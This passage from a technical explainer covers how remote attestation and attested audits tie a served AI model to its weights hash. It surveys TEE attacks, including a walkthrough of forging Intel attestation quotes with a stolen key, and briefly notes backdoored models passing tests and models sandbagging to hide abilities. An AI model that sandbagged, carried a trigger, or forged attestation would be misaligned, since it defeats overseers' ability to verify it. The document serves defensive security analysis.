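signature = Sign(hash(request) ‖ hash(answer) ‖ weights hash)

The chip needs to produce only one report for the key, and software can then sign thousands of answers with that key. Each signature typically takes well under a millisecond. If a server holds several models, the software can include the hash of the model it used.

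A signature also remains useful after the connection closes. Both ends of a TLS connection know the encryption keys, so TLS alone doesn't let a user prove to anyone else that a recorded answer came from the server. With the signed answer and the attestation report, a regulator or a customer in a dispute could later check which weights the measured software identified.

Signing makes relaying largely harmless if the customer only needs to know which model answered. A reseller can read a prompt, forward it to an attested server and return the signed answer, and the customer still gets an answer from 7c41. However, signatures don't keep the prompt secret from the reseller.

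Without the request hash, the reseller could return a genuine answer to a different prompt. The hash must cover everything the model receives, including hidden instructions and the settings for randomness and length. A nonce in the request prevents the reseller from reusing an old answer. To prevent the reseller from submitting the same prompt several times, the user has to choose the nonce, and the signing software has to refuse to answer the same nonce twice. Even then, anyone who steals the signing key can attach 7c41 to an answer from any model.

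## What does a hash prove when the weights are secret?

The hash 7c41 in the earlier examples belongs to published weights, so anyone can download the files, hash them and test the model. Google doesn't publish the weights of its Gemini models, so nobody outside the company can check a hash that Google announces this way. If a server reports that hash today and again next month, a user learns that it loaded the same bytes both times. Those bytes could still belong to a smaller model than the one advertised, if the company announced the smaller model's hash from the start.

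A verifier can then confirm only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE," as Imamura puts it (a digest is a hash). This has some use, because a provider that has committed to one hash can't switch to a cheaper model during busy hours without the hash changing. But the hash only identifies the model and doesn't show how it behaves. Sadeghi and Stüble made the same point about ordinary programs in 2004 and argued that attestation should cover a program's properties instead.

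Someone can establish a property of secret weights by testing them inside a TEE, which signs the result together with the weights' hash. If a server later reports the same hash, the result applies to the model on that server.

### From small classifiers to language models

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, built an early system of this kind. They wanted to make model cards verifiable. These are short documents in which developers describe a model's accuracy and limitations, and readers normally have to take them on trust. Laminator runs a test script in an Intel SGX enclave, an older type of TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole VM. The enclave signs three values:

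hash(model), hash(test set), accuracy

A second enclave runs the model for customers and signs the hashes of the model, the input and the output. Because both statements contain the model's hash, a customer can conclude that an output came from a model with a certain accuracy on a certain test set. An outside organization can vouch for the quality of the test set.

The six models in the experiments were small classifiers, the largest 59 MB. Attesting an accuracy test added at most 0.35 percent to its running time. Attesting a single answer added 40 to almost 4,000 percent, because the hardware attestation took 23 to 32 milliseconds and the smallest model needed less than one millisecond to answer. For the smallest model, signing answers in software with a key that was attested only once cut the added time from 29.7 to 0.9 milliseconds.

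Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system for language models in which the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The developer wants to keep the weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test secret so that the developer can't train the model on it. Their protocol has three steps:

1. **Preparation (optional).** A TEE quantizes the model and signs the hashes of the original and the quantized copy.
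2. **Audit.** The developer and the auditor check the TEE's attestation report and send it the encrypted weights and test. The TEE runs the test and publishes the overall result in a public log, with the hashes of the model and the test.
3. **Inference.** A new TEE downloads this record and includes it in its own report. It hashes the weights that the developer supplies, and shuts down if they don't match the audited hash. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model's hash and the audit result.

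The signature in the second step has to cover the result as well as the hashes, or someone could attach a different score to the same hashes. The paper's text includes the result in the signature, but its pseudocode signs only the hashes.

The team built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU support and required users to trust Amazon. It ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on Llama 3.1 8B. The enclave used a copy quantized to 4 bits to save memory.

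| | 4-bit, CPU in an enclave | 4-bit, CPU without an enclave | 16-bit, ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but this ratio matches the CPU without an enclave. The prices in the table put the enclave at about 48 times the cost of the GPU. Most of that increase came from using a CPU instead of a GPU, since the enclave itself slowed the CPU by only a tenth. The team expected confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

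The preparation step is a weak point. The team suggests that a developer could serve the full model and present the audit of the quantized copy as an approximation. But their MMLU scores differed by 7.5 points, partly because of precision and partly because the GPU version had a different context size. A user who wants a score for the model they are using needs an audit of its exact weights.

Chantasantitam and colleagues moved the tests to a GPU. Their system, PAL\*M, runs on Intel TDX and an H100, and can test 8-billion-parameter models without quantizing them. Its "proof of evaluation" contains the score, the GPU's attestation, and hashes of the weights, tokenizer and test set. Other proofs cover training, fine-tuning, quantization, single answers and chat sessions. They form a chain when the output hash of one is the input hash of the next, so a user could trace an answer back to a fine-tuning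 dataset.

Testing Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU took 7.93 minutes with attestation and 7.73 without. When the test set stayed on disk and PAL\*M hashed each question as it read it, the time rose from 7.80 to 8.78 minutes. A chat session with 50 prompts took 256 seconds with attestation and 227 without. The single-prompt test took 43.3 seconds instead of 14.5, mainly because PAL\*M hashed the 15 GB of weights again for that one proof. The paper reports this as a 66 percent overhead because it divides the extra time by the total, but the user waits three times as long. A server that hashes its weights once at startup would avoid most of this delay.

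The team also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a tool similar to ProVerif, and found no attacks. The analysis treats the CPU and GPU as one trusted unit and leaves out physical attacks.

Imamura's scheme, presented in October 2026, covers secret software in general and assumes that the developer may be dishonest. One TEE compiles the source code and signs the hashes of the source and the compiled program. Another TEE audits the same source, for example with a security scanner, and signs the findings. Weights need no compiling, so they need only the audit, which is a benchmark run in a confidential VM with a GPU. The open-source server program later reports the hash of the weights it has loaded. The compiling step could still help a company that also keeps its server code secret.

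The prototype implements much less than the design. It ran a scanner called Bandit on Python code inside SGX, with no language model, and Imamura does not report the overhead. PAL\*M is therefore better evidence that the overhead of testing a language model this way is acceptable.

### A test with secret weights

These experiments used public models or small ones trained for the purpose. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are secret. A smaller trial in 2024 had used GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset (Falcon, Wagh and colleagues, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*).

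*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the evaluation setup, a confidential VM on Google Cloud with Intel TDX and an H100. The evaluation institute AVERI used reserved prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark, which no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate set of prompts on content harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

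To stop each side's secret code from leaking the other's data, the design lets a party hide code only if that code calls only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out. Google's inference code didn't fully meet this condition, because rewriting its proprietary parts would have taken too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted the setup.

Trask and colleagues demonstrate the audit in their pilot, but they publish no scores and describe no step that links the tested weights to the machines serving Gemini's customers. Google also supplied the model, the cloud machine and the service that signed and verified the attestation report, and the researchers acknowledge that this increases the trust placed in the company. Outsiders would still have to trust that Google did not load a better-behaved model for the test.

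According to the paper, the main obstacle is now legal agreements and code review, not computing cost. The US government is interested too. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces a research agreement between OpenMined and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation on evaluating models that must stay confidential.

### From a score to an answer

An auditor might test a secret model whose weights have the digest D = 93ad. If 12 of its answers to 500 prompts are toxic, its toxicity score is S = 2.4 percent.

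1. The audit machine signs a record that contains the hash of the audit program, the weights hash 93ad, the hash of the test set, the test settings and the score.
2. The user checks the signature and confirms that the first hash belongs to a published audit program, which hashes the same weights it tests. The user also confirms that the auditor vouches for the test set.
3. The user attests the serving machine with a fresh nonce, over a connection bound to the report. The report shows software e09b and weights 93ad.
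4. The two weights hashes match. The user may conclude that the model now answering gave toxic answers to 12 of those 500 prompts.

The audit record can be months old and needs no nonce because, as Imamura explains, it certifies a finished computation. But if the chip maker revokes the audit machine's firmware version, the record no longer passes verification and someone has to run the test again. If the test uses random sampling, the second score may differ from the first.

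Using S as a guide to the answers the user will get requires several assumptions.

| Assumption | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| Nobody has broken the protection of either machine | An attacker signs a false score or a false weights hash |
| The audit program tests the weights it hashes | The score belongs to another model |
| Both machines hash the weights in the same way | Identical weights appear not to match |
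| The server answers only from the weights it hashed | An adapter or another model changes the answers |
| The serving settings match the tested ones | The same weights behave differently |
| The developer hasn't seen the test | The model has learned to pass it |
| The developer hasn't chosen the best of many results | The score is partly luck |
| The benchmark measures what it claims to | A good score doesn't mean safe answers |
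| The model behaves the same in tests and in use | The score describes only its behavior in tests |

The first assumption depends partly on who hosts the audit, because someone with physical access to a machine may be able to extract its signing key. Imamura recommends a neutral host with no reason to cheat, such as a cloud company. Google's pilot shows that a cloud company isn't neutral when it is also the developer.

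Hashing the same weights in different ways causes false alarms, but it doesn't let substituted weights pass the check. For example, Tinfoil's root hashes never equal a plain SHA-256 hash of the same weights. An auditor has to use the server's format or sign both hashes.

Settings are a more serious gap, because a weights hash doesn't cover them. Schnabl and colleagues tested toxicity at a temperature of 0.3, with a short instruction to be a helpful assistant. A server could load the same weights with a very different hidden instruction and still report the right hash. The audit record therefore has to list the settings, and the serving machine's measured configuration has to fix them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a similar approach in Microsoft Azure's confidential inference service, whose public attestation policy specifies the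 approved versions of the model, server software and system prompt. Even so, no test can match every temperature and conversation that users will choose.

A developer can also pick a favorable result without forging anything. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same 4-bit weights on MMLU in three CPU setups and got 51.4, 52.6 and 48.6 percent, a spread they attribute to random sampling. A developer could publish the 52.6 percent result and discard the rest. Imamura concedes that a certificate doesn't show that "no audit ever failed," and advises relying parties to specify in advance which audits they require. Relying parties would also have to fix the random seed or ask for the average of several runs.

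### Behavior outside the test

Even if every assumption in the table holds, a certified score provides little information about behavior that the test didn't cover. A model that gives toxic answers to 0.6 percent of prompts would still have a 0.994^500, or about 5 percent, chance of giving none in a test of 500 such prompts. With a million similar prompts a day, it would produce about 6,000 toxic answers daily. This estimate doesn't apply to prompts unlike those in the test. A model trained to misbehave when it sees a certain phrase would pass any test without that phrase, and all the signatures would be valid.

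Models may also deliberately do badly on a test, for instance to hide a dangerous ability. Schnabl and colleagues mention this as a problem with current audits, but their protocol can't detect it because the weights are the same in the test and in use.

The other designs don't claim to solve this either. Duddu and colleagues write that attestation "guarantees the computations done, not their correctness." Imamura takes the quality of the audit as given and leaves the relying party to decide how much to rely on a result, which depends on the kind of audit. A formal proof can establish that a program always has a property under stated assumptions, whereas a benchmark shows only how the model behaved on its prompts. Imamura notes that fewer kinds of audit are possible when there is no source code to examine, as with weights.

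An ordinary published score has the same limits, and readers also can't verify which model received it. Certification lets them verify that, and it can catch honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version after an audit. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that if an audit misses something, users show the signed answer to a regulator. The auditor can then add the prompt to the next test.

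## Who has to be trusted, and how have software and firmware attacks broken that trust?

An audit record or a signed answer is only as reliable as the machine that signs it. Confidential computing is meant to spare users from trusting the host's operating system, hypervisor and administrators. Users still have to trust the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware, software and services whose failure would make a report false. Research prototypes usually assume that most of it is sound. Chantasantitam and colleagues, for instance, assume that Intel's CPU and TDX module work as described and that the H100's hardware is trustworthy.

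### The trusted computing base of one H100 server

| Component | What its failure could allow | Can an outsider inspect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's or AMD's signing keys | false CPU reports that pass every check | no |
| CPU and its microcode | the host reads or alters the VM | no |
| Intel's TDX module or AMD's SEV firmware | the CPU signs false measurements | partly, since both makers have published some source code |
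| NVIDIA's signing keys | a fake GPU passes as genuine, or altered firmware starts | no |
| GPU firmware | the host reads or replaces weights in GPU memory | no |
| NVIDIA's reference manifests | flawed firmware counts as approved | anyone can read the values, but not derive them from source code |
| NVIDIA's revocation service | a stolen GPU key keeps working | only its answers |
| The cloud's boot firmware | hidden code runs before the VM's own system | partly |
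| Kernel, drivers and startup code in the VM | substituted weights load unnoticed | mostly, if the operator publishes them |
| Inference server | another model answers | yes, if it is open source |
| Verifier | the user accepts a bad report | yes, if the user runs open-source software |

Outsiders can read more of the CPU makers' firmware than of NVIDIA's. *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-month review of the TDX module's source code and of the two programs that load it. The review left out MCHECK, the Intel firmware that verifies the system's security configuration, although the security of all three programs depends on it. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) notes that AMD has published the source of its SEV firmware for one processor generation, Zen 4. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing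 Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the IBM and Ohio State team, reports that the GPU kernel driver is the only open-source component of NVIDIA's system.

This lack of openness is common. *SoK* (Wang, Huang and colleagues) surveyed 51 designs for protecting GPUs and other accelerators, and only 12 had released their source code. Most of the 51 also lacked some of the support needed to ensure that attestation gives correct results. A smaller guest system can shorten the list of trusted software but not eliminate it. *EnclaveX* (2026) builds on a platform that isolates individual services, yet its verifier still fetches the GPU's reference manifests from NVIDIA.

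The cloud's boot firmware is hard to check even when the cloud company publishes something about it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google withholds the source code of its boot firmware and builds it with proprietary tools, and that the public project the firmware derives from doesn't build reproducibly. Publishing the source alone therefore wouldn't let outsiders confirm that it matches the firmware Google runs.

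Microsoft has published the source code of its paravisor, a layer of software that runs inside a confidential VM on Azure, beneath the customer's system. But according to the essay, outsiders can't confirm that the running paravisor was built from that code. On Azure's TDX machines, the MRTD register holds the measurement of the paravisor, and a virtual TPM that the paravisor manages holds the measurements of the customer's system. A back door in the paravisor could therefore falsify the measurements of everything that starts after it.

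The inference server is ordinary software and needs regular patches. For example, NVIDIA tells users in its *Security Bulletin* (2026) for the Triton inference server to install a newer version.

### Legal compulsion

A government could order a company in the trusted computing base to help with an attack. The essay on permissionless TEEs argues that a cloud company could be forced to capture data as it leaves the VM, since the company controls the hypervisor, the network and the firmware updates. Intel or AMD could be forced to hand over the signing keys of particular processors, though the essay calls this speculative because it assumes that the makers keep the necessary root keys. CENSUS states that Intel can derive a processor's PCK, which supports the assumption for Intel. Anyone with such a key could sign a report showing 7c41 for a machine that runs 21fa.

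The essay mentions national security letters, which are US demands for records that forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The US government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. The essay cites no case in which one was used to obtain an attestation key or change a TEE's firmware, and it isn't clear that a demand for records could force a company to alter its products.

The argument is also stronger for privacy than for model identity. A government has more reason to read prompts than to help an operator save money with a cheaper model. But if a foreign regulator wants to check a model that a state agency runs, the agency's government could have power over the cloud company or the chip maker.

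### Attacks that alter a VM or forge its report

The attacks below require control of the host, which the operator or its cloud company normally has. None of them requires physical access.

When a VM starts, the host gives it ACPI tables, which describe the machine's devices. These tables can contain small programs, which the VM's kernel runs with access to all of the VM's memory. *BadAML* (Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues, 2025) used such programs to run arbitrary code in Linux and Windows VMs without affecting attestation. The code could replace 7c41 with 21fa in a running server, and the next attestation report would look the same.

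The team's fix lets ACPI programs access only unencrypted memory, and it worked on 18 cloud VMs. It slows each of these accesses by 14.7 percent on Linux and 75.8 percent on Windows, according to the slides for *BadAML*. The slowdown hardly matters because ACPI programs rarely access memory, and mostly do so during startup. A 2026 Linux ACPI patch from Privasys would apply a similar rule.

Intel's virtual firmware can also measure the tables into RTMR0. But according to the essay, Google publishes no signed reference values for them, so a verifier can't easily tell a malicious table from a normal one. A verifier that ignores RTMR0 because its value varies gets no protection from this measurement.

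Other attacks exploit the processor itself. CacheWarp, published in November 2023, made third-generation AMD EPYC processors discard a VM's most recent writes to memory, so the VM read old values instead. Researchers used it to log in to a VM without a password and become its administrator. AMD fixed the flaw by updating the microcode, the low-level software inside the processor.

In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) manipulated a VM's stack pointer, which marks where a program keeps its working data. They found that SEV-SNP can't guarantee integrity while simultaneous multithreading, which runs two tasks on one processor core, is on. AMD's attestation report includes the VM's policy on multithreading, so a verifier can reject VMs that permit it.

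Google's researchers found a flaw in AMD processors that let a host administrator load malicious microcode and break both the confidentiality and the integrity of a VM. The processors are supposed to accept only microcode that AMD has signed, but they checked the signature improperly. AMD disclosed the flaw in February 2025 and added Zen 5 to the affected products in April, so the list now includes the first through fifth generations of EPYC server processors. The fix required new microcode and, on some processors, new SEV firmware that makes the fix visible in the attestation report. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* mention no evidence of exploitation.

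Two more attacks target the table, stored in ordinary memory, that SEV-SNP uses to keep the host out of a VM's pages. *RMPocalypse* (2025) compromised this protection on all AMD processors that support SEV-SNP. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) modified the motherboard's firmware, which AMD's threat model treats as untrusted. The modified firmware changed the routing inside the chip so that some of the security processor's writes never reached the table. The host could then read and change the VM's memory and forge attestation reports.

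Giersfeld and colleagues also forged reports, on Zen 4 and Zen 5. They made the security processor change settings that the host isn't allowed to change, which switched off a barrier between external devices and the VM's memory. The attack took 1 to 25 milliseconds and succeeded every time. AMD acknowledged it and issued two CVEs.

A forged report is especially useful to an operator who wants to substitute a model, because the operator can start any software and get the chip to sign a report identifying it as e09b. BadAML and CacheWarp require the operator to start the approved VM and then tamper with it.

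Several of Intel's known flaws are in live migration, which moves a running VM to another server. A helper VM on each side arranges the encryption keys for the move. Hania and colleagues found that a malicious host could supply its own helper, learn the keys, and edit the VM's recorded measurements while they were outside the TDX module's protection. After the import, the module would sign a report containing the false measurements. Intel fixed this in version 1.5.05 of the TDX module by preserving the helper's hash through the move and including it in the report.

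Google and Intel reviewed migration again in 2025 (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*). They found five vulnerabilities and 35 other bugs and weaknesses, according to SecurityWeek. One vulnerability let the host make a migrating VM debuggable, and the trade magazine CRN reports that the host could do this after the VM had completed attestation. Intel disclosed and fixed that vulnerability in February 2026. The attestation report shows whether a VM can migrate, so a verifier can avoid this risk by accepting only VMs that can't.

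More TDX flaws became public on August 11, 2026. An advisory from Intel (2026) describes an improper authentication flaw in the TDX module that Intel employees found. Google Cloud warns that the flaws disclosed that day could let a malicious host bypass attestation checks or decrypt a VM's memory.

Severity scores can understate the risk these flaws pose to remote attestation. Hania and colleagues score the attack that forges a report through migration at 6.0 out of 10, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) scores Fabricked at 5.9. Both count as medium, partly because the scoring system gives a lower score when an attacker needs administrator rights. In remote attestation, the operator the user wants to check may already have those rights.

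### Attacks that only leak

In *TDXRay* (2026), Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues recovered users' prompts from TDX VMs without decrypting any memory. Before a language model processes a prompt, its tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a table. The host can't read the table in the VM, but it can observe which 64-byte sections of memory the VM uses. The tokenizer's hash function is public, so the sequence of lookups reveals the text. Tokenization happens on the CPU, before the prompt reaches the GPU, so a confidential GPU doesn't prevent the attack.

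All three Intel Xeon processors the team tested were vulnerable. The team notified Intel and several AI companies in November 2025, but Intel excludes such side channels from TDX's threat model. As a software fix, the team wrote a tokenizer that accesses memory in the same pattern for every input. The team considers the slowdown acceptable for Llama 3.2's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

HyperTheft (2024) used patterns in encrypted memory to reconstruct the weights of neural networks running in AMD confidential VMs. AMD's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so a host that watches the ciphertext can see when a value returns. AMD's Zen 5 processors can hide the ciphertext from the host. The attacked networks ran on the CPU, so the attack doesn't carry over directly to weights in an H100's memory.

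Neither result lets an operator pass off 21fa as 7c41. Theft matters only if the weights are secret, and even then the thief gets a copy, which harms the owner but doesn't change the model on the server.

A leak undermines a claim about the weights only if it exposes a signing key. TDXRay also recovered an encryption key, from an old implementation of the AES cipher that researchers use as a benchmark. Modern cryptographic software usually avoids memory accesses that depend on the key, so the result doesn't show that current signing keys are at risk. But a server that signs its answers with software lacking this precaution could expose its key this way.

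Losing the hardware's attestation key is worse, because an attacker who has it can forge the whole report. In 2018, the Foreshadow attack used only software to extract such a key from the quoting enclave of Intel's older SGX technology. Intel had to update the affected processors. Intel TDX, which runs confidential VMs, also relies on an SGX quoting enclave to sign its quotes, so a similar leak would affect those VMs too.

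### NVIDIA's firmware in 2026

No flaw in the H100's confidential computing firmware appears to have become public in 2026. The closest cases concern other products or components. *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)* is a customer's question on NVIDIA's developer forum about a severity-8.8 driver bug from May. The driver inside a confidential VM is part of the trusted computing base. The GPU report identifies the driver release but doesn't measure the kernel driver itself, so the CPU report has to cover it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) describes a firmware flaw in the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer.

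Gu and colleagues found some minor leaks on the H100 in 2025. They timed 4,394 transfers between the CPU and the GPU's system processor, and transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than small ones. A host that measures these times could learn something about the GPU's workload, but could not use them to change it.

The lack of known flaws is weak evidence that the firmware is secure, because few outsiders can look for them. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study Intel's chips too but gave up because the relevant checks were proprietary and undocumented. They chose AMD because it had documentation and an open-source reference implementation. AMD's longer list of interconnect attacks may therefore partly reflect its greater openness.

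### How a fix reaches the verifier

A patched server and a vulnerable one can run the same VM with the same weights. A verifier distinguishes them by the firmware versions in the report. AMD publishes a minimum SEV firmware version for each flaw, shown here in decimal:

| Processor | Minimum for the microcode flaw | Minimum for Fabricked |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | 24 | 29, plus a mitigation flag |
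| EPYC 9004 | 23 | 28 |

An EPYC 9004 server that reports version 25 meets the minimum for the microcode flaw but is still vulnerable to Fabricked. An operator who uses Fabricked to forge a VM's measurements shouldn't be able to raise the reported version too, since the security processor derives its signing key from the firmware versions. A verifier that enforces the new minimum can therefore reject the forged report.

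The verifier first has to know the minimum version to accept. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025. AMD released the main server fixes in November and December, but didn't publish the bulletin with the minimum versions until April 14, 2026. A user who relied on AMD's bulletins would have kept accepting vulnerable servers for more than four months after the first fixes.

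Version numbers don't show every fix either. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) covers an attack that needs physical access. The fix for EPYC 7003 processors didn't change the bootloader's version number. A separate flag in the attestation report shows whether a server has the fix.

Intel publishes signed data about which versions are current, and verification software uses it to return a status such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate". After disclosing a flaw, Intel releases new data immediately, but only verifiers that request the "early" version receive it. The default data changes 12 months later. Intel says it waits because marking unpatched machines as out of date immediately could cut off many users.

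According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, the default data will not reflect the TDX flaws disclosed on February 10, 2026, until February 10, 2027. For example, a fourth-generation Xeon server needs TDX module 1.5.24 to fix the migration flaw that Google found. A server that still has version 1.5.16 but is otherwise current can pass as "UpToDate" by default in December 2026. The delay gives operators time to install updates, but a dishonest operator can use that year to exploit a publicly known flaw.

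Users can be stricter by requesting the early data. Intel's Trust Authority service also returns the date of the machine's update level and a list of relevant security advisories. If Intel discloses another flaw during the 12 months, a verifier can request the data for a particular disclosure by its number, according to Intel's community forum. Intel stops giving a processor any positive status from the first round of security updates after its support ends.

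The verifier's own software can also contain bugs. Intel's verification library could omit advisories about the TDX module from its list, a problem Intel first identified with its updates of autumn 2024. The status and date remained correct, but a user who searched the list for a particular flaw could miss it. Intel fixed the library in version 1.24 in late 2025. In August 2026, Intel (2026) published an advisory on what seems to be the same bug.

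Cloud companies often install fixes before the public learns of a flaw. Google Cloud says it had already updated its servers when it announced the August 2026 flaws. Flashbots' *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) says the company had also already updated its affected systems, although it still planned to patch some other hosts. A remote user can't confirm that a fix was installed if the verifier accepts both old and new versions.

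Version checks also don't help against a stolen key for a fully updated machine. The chip maker has to revoke that key's certificate, which it can do only after someone discovers the theft. Verifiers then need the new revocation list, and an operator might try to block their connection so they can't get it. A careful verifier rejects the machine if it can't get a recent list.

Strict checks sometimes reject machines that haven't been tampered with. NVIDIA warns that some Hopper GPUs fail attestation after a repair that permanently turns off a faulty memory channel. The repair changes the GPU's measurements, and drivers older than 550.127.05 don't recognize the new values as legitimate. Updating the driver fixes this but also changes the VM's disk image, so the user needs new reference values for the CPU report.

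## What can someone with physical access to the server forge?

Someone who opens the server can place an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module. Everything the processor stores in that module then passes through the board, which can record the data or interfere with it. Chip makers could fix most of the attacks in the previous section with an update, but they can't fix this kind that way. Researchers published four such attacks between September 2025 and September 2026, and three of them produced forged Intel attestation reports that passed verification.

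### Why encrypted memory still gives secrets away

A confidential VM's data leaves the processor only in encrypted form. According to Sakurai, current processors calculate each block's ciphertext from a key, the block's physical address and its content:

ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, content)

While the key stays the same, writing the same content to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Cryptographers call such encryption deterministic. The alternative is to mix in a value that changes with every write. In this toy example, a program makes four writes:

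| Write | Address | Content | Deterministic ciphertext | Ciphertext with a changing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | yes | 4be1 | 62d9 |
| 2 | A | no | 90c7 | 17fa |
| 3 | A | yes | 4be1 | c320 |
| 4 | B | yes | d2a6 | 8d55 |

An eavesdropper can't decrypt any of these strings, but with deterministic encryption they can see that writes 1 and 3 are equal. If the program's source code shows that write 1 is always "yes", the eavesdropper knows that write 3 is "yes" too. Write 4 doesn't match because it goes to another address. The last column has no matches.

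Signing software is a good target because it processes a secret key in small pieces, and each piece determines which of several known values the program uses next. Someone who recognizes those values by their ciphertexts can reconstruct the key. The usual defense against attacks like TDXRay is to avoid memory accesses that depend on the key. This hides which addresses the program uses, but an attacker can still tell when a value repeats.

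The formula also does not distinguish new data from old. If someone puts 4be1 back at address A after write 2, the processor decrypts it to "yes" and continues. The memory lacks freshness, the assurance that a block holds the latest value written to it. *YAVIN* (2026), a paper on secure processing inside memory, notes that the usual encryption method, AES-XTS, provides neither freshness nor integrity.

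Intel's early SGX, which ran on consumer processors, encrypted memory with a changing value but protected only a few hundred megabytes. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel gave up this stronger protection when it moved SGX to servers and raised the limit to 1 TB.

The overhead of freshness grows with the memory. A processor can keep a counter for each block and protect the counters with a hash tree whose root stays on the chip, much as dm-verity protects a disk. An 8-byte counter for every 64-byte block would take up space equal to an eighth of the protected memory. If each level of the tree combines eight entries, 256 MB needs 8 levels and 1 TB needs 12. Unlike a disk of weights, memory changes constantly, and every write changes hashes up to the root. The chip can store recently used parts of the tree, but the tree for 1 TB is about 4,000 times as large as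 the one for 256 MB, so the processor would have to fetch far more of it from memory.

### Four attacks in a year

The attacks differ in the memory they work on and in whether they only read the traffic or change it.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 | September 2026 |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 | DDR5 |
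| What the device does | redirects memory accesses | reads ciphertext | reads ciphertext | suppresses writes |
| Technologies | SGX, SEV-SNP | SGX | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
| Equipment | under €50 | under $1,000 | under $1,000 | $159 in parts |
| Time | limited access | under 45 minutes | 3 or about 15 minutes | minutes to install |
| Main result | secrets from protected memory | an Intel signing key | an Intel signing key that also works for TDX | a false TDX launch measurement |

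All four assume that the attacker also controls the server's operating system or hypervisor, as an operator who owns the machine normally does.

KU Leuven presented Battering RAM as a way around Intel's and AMD's fixes for BadRAM, a 2024 attack. Its interposer at first behaves like an ordinary part of the server. Later it silently redirects accesses for protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, which lets the attacker corrupt or replay encrypted memory (The Hacker News, 2025).

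Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, a passive attack that reads data without changing it. They used it to extract a signing key from a server with SGX and forged reports that Intel's verification library accepted. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, they used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX to keep data private, and received the secret from which the network derives its keys.

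Both attacks worked only on DDR4, an older memory type, and Intel (2025) described them as specific to its third-generation Xeon processors. TDX servers with DDR5 still seemed safe in practice. An earlier project had put the cost of tapping a memory bus at about $170,000.

TEE.fail brought the cost below $1,000 by using secondhand equipment. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected. Published times for the attack differ. Goodin (2025) calls it a "three-minute attack" in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, while the essay on permissionless TEEs gives about 15 minutes. Chuang and colleagues' conference summary gives no time. The difference would matter to an intruder in a guarded data center, but very little to an operator who can work on its own server all day.

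### From a stolen key to a false weights hash

Chuang and colleagues extracted a PCK, the processor-specific key that certifies attestation keys, from a processor that Intel's verification software rated "UpToDate". They could then certify their own attestation keys and sign anything with them. In one test, they forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, which passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

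Suppose an operator extracts the PCK from its own Xeon server, then runs the quantized copy, 21fa, on a cheap machine without a TEE. When a user asks for proof that the advertised model is running, a short program on that machine writes and signs a quote.

| What the user checks | Why the forged quote passes |
|---|---|
| Certificate chain | Intel certified the stolen key when it still belonged only to the processor |
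| Revocation list | Intel doesn't know about the theft |
| Update status | the key comes from an up-to-date processor |
| Software, e09b | the operator copies the published hash |
| Weights, 7c41 | the operator copies the published hash |
| Nonce, 58d2 | the operator signs after receiving it |
| Channel binding | the operator enters a value from its own connection to the user |

The defenses from earlier sections don't help. No kernel is checking disk reads with dm-verity, and no measured program is rehashing the weights every hour. The forged quote only contains the values that such software would have produced. The operator could forge an audit record in the same way and give a secret model any score.

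Goodin points out that the machine sending the quote doesn't need an Intel processor. One stolen key could therefore sign quotes for a whole fleet of servers. But those quotes would all trace back to the same processor, so a verifier that compares them might notice one chip apparently running in hundreds of servers. A verifier that accepts only listed processors would also reject quotes signed with a key stolen from an unlisted one. Most users have no such list and accept any processor that Intel certifies.

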